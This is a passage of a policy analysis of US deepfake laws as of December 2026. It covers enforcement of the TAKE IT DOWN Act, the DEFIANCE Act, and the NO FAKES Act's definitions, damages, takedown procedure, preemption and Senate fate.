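A federal court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison on September 8. Rep. María Elvira Salazar had said in April that the conviction "proves the TAKE IT DOWN Act is working", in her office's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The case is weaker evidence than she claimed. The Act's maximum terms are two and three years per offense, so most of the sentence probably reflects his other crimes, and the Act applied only to what he published in the last weeks of his campaign. The law did matter in one respect, because Ohio had no statute specifically on deepfakes, as Cole notes. A better test would be the prosecution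 of someone who posted a single fake and stalked nobody. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

Federal authorities have also seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for distributing sexual deepfakes. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act.

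The FTC began enforcing the law's platform requirements on May 19 and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints (FTC, 2026). It had sent reminders the week before to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal procedure.

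Dean, Salazar, Cruz and Klobuchar wrote to the FTC on the law's first anniversary, the day the duty began. They asked for a briefing on how the FTC would handle complaints, what staff and money it had for investigations, where platforms were falling short and whether the agency needed more powers, according to Dean's office.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases is little evidence either way about whether the agency is favoring some platforms. Its reminder to X, whose owner Elon Musk had worked in the Trump administration, is mildly reassuring, but a reminder is easy to send.

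### The DEFIANCE Act

Dean also supports the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Federal law has allowed such suits over real intimate images since 2022, and the bill would extend that right to victims of AI-made images. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in May 2025, with Dingell among the first cosponsors. According to PRIA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, Dean became a cosponsor on February 4, 2026, three weeks after the Senate passed its version. Dozens of other members also signed on that winter.

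The bill would fill two of the gaps in the TAKE IT DOWN Act by letting victims sue and by covering people who knowingly make a sexual deepfake without consent, even if they never publish it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 when the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

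The Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed an earlier version in 2024 because it expected that version to have little effect on valuable speech. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who cosponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, objected that the earlier version was too broad and that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits.

Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17, 2026 to press for a House vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The House had not voted by December 2, and the bill will die if there is no vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

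## The NO FAKES Act, from the 2024 House bill to the Senate objections of 2026

Salazar introduced the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act, in the House in September 2024, with Dean again as the leading Democrat. Like the No AI FRAUD Act, it would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and likeness, but living people could only license that right, not sell it. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lead the Senate companion bill.

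The 2024 bill already had a notice and takedown system. The April 2025 version, H.R. 2794, added a duty to block repeat uploads, liability for cloning tools and a way to unmask anonymous users. EFF attacked all three additions in a post that Techdirt republished as *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*. The May 2026 version, H.R. 8915, added a counter-notice, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). OpenAI and IBM had backed the Senate bill in 2024, and YouTube joined them in April 2025. By May 2026, the endorsers also included TikTok and the Motion Picture Association, which had not endorsed the No AI FRAUD Act. Spotify and the Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services,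 welcomed the latest changes but said the bill still needed work.

The Senate Judiciary Committee reported S. 4591 with an amendment on June 24, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Coons and Blackburn offered, replaces the bill's entire text. The House bill, H.R. 8915, has the May wording, which gives users fewer grounds for contesting a removal than the substitute does.

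### A narrower definition

Under the Senate text, a digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings, images and videos in which the person did not perform, as well as real performances whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. It excludes remixing and remastering authorized by the copyright holder.

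This definition excludes most of the examples that critics used against the No AI FRAUD Act. A *South Park* character is not realistic, a comedian's impression of Joe Biden is not computer-generated, and a filter on a holiday photograph does not change its fundamental character. The bill does not create a right in a person's style, although EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) still describes it as creating a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style". A song in Drake's style is not a replica if nobody would mistake the voice for his.

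### Licenses and rights after death

A living adult can license the right for at most ten years at a time. The person must sign a written license that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. For someone under 18, the limit is five years, a court must approve the license, and it ends when the person turns 18. Works made under a license can stay in circulation after it expires.

These rules address much of Rothman's objection to the earlier bill. A record label could not own Taylor Swift's voice, and it could not use the bill to stop recordings that she sings herself, because those are not replicas.

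But EFF and nine other groups argued in a June 2026 letter that people could still lose control of their faces and voices for years. They gave the examples of a background actor who signs a release on set and someone who clicks through an app's terms of service. The second example is plausible because federal law generally treats electronic signatures as valid. The No AI FRAUD Act also required a lawyer for many licenses, but this bill does not. The user's best argument would be that the terms did not describe the uses specifically enough. The bill's limits on licenses do not apply where a collective bargaining agreement on digital replicas governs the deal, so a union actor would depend on what the union had negotiated.

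After a person dies, the right passes to the heirs, who may sell it. It lasts ten years and can be renewed for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. For each renewal, the holder must show authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office. The right also covers people who are already dead. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could register the right and keep it until 2047.

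Keeping an old recording on sale counts as public use, so a singer's family could keep the right without releasing new songs in an artificial voice. This weakens Rothman's complaint that such laws push families to commercialize the dead. But most families have no recordings to sell and would lose the right after ten years.

### Who is liable, and for how much

The bill prohibits making an unauthorized replica available to the public, but not creating one and keeping it private. It also prohibits offering a tool that is primarily designed to copy specific, identified people without permission, that has little other commercial purpose, or that the seller promotes for that use.

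An ordinary person is liable only if they know the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. Someone who reposts a fake in good faith can avoid liability by deleting it promptly after learning the truth. A platform that hosts users' material generally becomes liable only after it receives a valid complaint or a court order. Broadband providers and qualifying nonprofit libraries are exempt, as are accredited nonprofit schools and universities for noncommercial activities.

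The developer of a general-purpose AI model is not liable for the replicas its customers publish, unless the model meets the definition of a cloning tool. That protection and the safe harbor for platforms probably explain much of the technology industry's support. OpenAI and YouTube would get one federal rule that they can afford to follow.

The person copied can sue, or a parent if the person is under 18. So can a licensee, an heir, or a record label with an exclusive contract with the artist. They have three years from when they discovered the violation, or should have discovered it. The statutory damages depend on the defendant:

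| Defendant | Unauthorized replica | Cloning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |
| Any other company or organization | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |

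At $5,000 a copy, a service that ignored the rules would owe $200,000 for 40 copies of a video and would reach the $750,000 cap at 150. The clause also counts each "display" and "transmission", so a court could decide that 150 people watching a single copy is enough to reach the cap.

A plaintiff can instead claim actual damages plus the defendant's profits if the total is higher. This wording settles the ambiguity in the No AI FRAUD Act's damages clause. The uploader who made $9,000 in profit and caused $2,000 in damage would owe $11,000, not $14,000. Courts can add punitive damages for willful violations. A winning plaintiff always recovers reasonable legal fees, while a winning defendant recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

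### One video, from complaint to return

Suppose a satirist posts a realistic AI video to a large video site on May 30. In it, a governor announces that she will sell the state's highways to pay for her campaign. The governor wants the video removed before her primary on June 9.

1. **Notice.** On June 1 she sends a complaint to the agent whom the site has registered with the Copyright Office. She gives her contact details, identifies the video and signs, electronically if she likes. She must state a good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exclusions, such as the one for satire, applies.
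2. **Removal.** To keep its safe harbor, the site must take the video down as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". There is no fixed deadline like the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48 hours. The site must also take reasonable steps to notify both sides promptly. No judge has looked at the video.
3. **Digital fingerprint.** The site removes copies with the same fingerprint that anyone uploads after it has processed the complaint. Copies that were already up need their own complaints.
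4. **Counter-notice.** On June 3 the satirist signs a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary. He gives his address and telephone number, explains briefly why the video is satire, swears to his good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and agrees that the governor can sue him in federal court. The site sends her a copy.
5. **Possible return.** If the site chooses to restore the video, it must wait at least 14 days, until June 17. If the governor sues, the video has to stay down or come down again.

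Even though the satirist has done everything right, his video doesn't return until eight days after the primary, and the site can decline to restore it at all.

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the bill's counter-notice as modeled on the one in copyright law, but the bill's version is harder to use. Copyright law accepts an electronic signature and requires no notary. It also sets a deadline for restoring the material, whereas this bill sets only a minimum wait. The May text, as Manatt quotes it, would let the satirist argue that the video was not a replica, that he had permission or that a listed exclusion applied. The Senate text also lets him use any other valid legal defense, which presumably includes the First Amendment.

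The counter-notice would have identified him, even if he had wanted to remain anonymous. Without one, the governor could still ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify him. She would need to submit a copy of her complaint and a sworn statement that she would use his name only to protect her rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and no judge has to decide first whether her claim has merit.

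### Removal before judgment

EFF's allies in the June letter included the ACLU, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They warned of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone can get speech they dislike removed by complaining. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar case. In May, Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, listed "free speech advocates" among the bill's champions, but several of the best-known ones oppose it.

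When the sponsors introduced the bill in May, Coons said they had strengthened it "without compromising Americans' free speech rights". The bill's text gives that claim some support. It excludes replicas in news and sports coverage if relevant to the story, and replicas in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. Documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictionalized ones, may use replicas as long as they do not create the false impression that the person took part. The bill also excludes fleeting uses. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

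This list is better than the No AI FRAUD Act's balancing test, and the governor's video would probably qualify. But the satire exclusion requires the use to be "consistent with the public interest" and "bona fide", and a moderator cannot reliably predict how a judge will apply those words.

EFF objects that the bill doesn't protect a platform's judgment about whether something is satire, and that one wrong guess could cost up to $750,000 per work. The first point is correct. A platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a replica, but the bill has no such rule for a platform that reasonably believed a replica was satire. The $750,000 figure is less realistic because it applies to services that have made no good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. A platform with a working system that misjudged one video would more likely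 owe $25,000.

That is still enough to influence a platform's decisions. If a platform is 90 percent sure that a court would rule that the governor's video is satire, the expected damages from keeping it up are $2,500, before legal fees. Few videos earn that much, and taking one down costs the platform almost nothing.

The counter-notice makes restoring a video less risky for a platform, which keeps its safe harbor if it follows the steps. Before May 2026, as EFF complained, the bill required the user to go to court within 14 days, which most creators cannot afford. The remaining problems are mostly delay and effort. They will matter most for political speech, which dates quickly, and for people who cannot safely give their names.

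The bill also punishes false complaints, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Someone who knowingly and falsely claims that a video is an unauthorized replica, or that no exclusion applies, owes at least $25,000. Failing to consider those questions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This should deter careless mass complaints, but a governor who sincerely thinks a joke about her is not satire would owe nothing. A satirist who files a counter-notice risks the same penalty for misrepresentation, and it will probably frighten him more than her.

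EFF is right that platforms will need filters, but the filters would be fairly narrow. A fingerprint must be specific enough that a false match is practically impossible, and the bill imposes no general duty to monitor uploads, so a platform would not have to search for every video that shows the governor's face. But the filter cannot recognize context, so a journalist who reposts the identical file with a caption saying it is fake would probably lose the post. A troll who crops the video might get it past the filter.

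EFF has also argued that names and likenesses are facts, and that Congress has no power to create property rights in facts. This is a serious objection to a right based on Congress's copyright power. But the bill covers conduct that affects interstate commerce, which suggests that its drafters are relying on the broader commerce power.

### Which state laws would survive

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is one of the things the industry most wants from the bill. The Senate text would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but with large exceptions. State laws in place on January 2, 2025 that cover replicas or the tools that make them would survive. States could also keep passing laws specifically on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

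Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, so its protection for voices and its rule on cloning tools would remain in force. A state that passed a similar law in 2027 could not enforce it against an unauthorized replica in a film, though it probably could against one in an ordinary advertisement.

This clause would leave in place much of the patchwork of state laws that Salazar's office had said the bill would resolve. People in states without a right of publicity would gain a federal claim, and Dean's argument depends most on that gain. Companies would still have to follow the older state laws, and states could do little to fill gaps that Congress had missed.

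### The Senate in 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But three Republicans who voted for it, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, had First Amendment concerns, S&P Global (2026) reported. The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists sixteen sponsors, eight from each party.

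Blackburn was also negotiating with the White House over a larger package. It would have combined the NO FAKES Act with children's online safety rules, age verification and limits on state AI laws, a spokesperson told ArcaMax. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that Cruz asked whether the bill might cover the AI images Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn answered that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".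 Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn but objected "at least as of now".

The satire exclusion addresses Cruz's concern if a case gets to court, but it does less to keep a video online before then. His own TAKE IT DOWN Act gives users even fewer safeguards, although it covers only intimate images. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary vote despite his objection, but that takes floor time, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

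The House bill has made less progress. It went to the Judiciary Committee on May 20, and wtfvote.us' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action as of June. If neither chamber acts in time, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers of that Congress in November, according to O'Mara's *2026 election results* (2026). Dean's party will therefore run the House Judiciary Committee, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship, though he can still object. The bill will also lose at least one of its lead senators, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who did not seek re-election.
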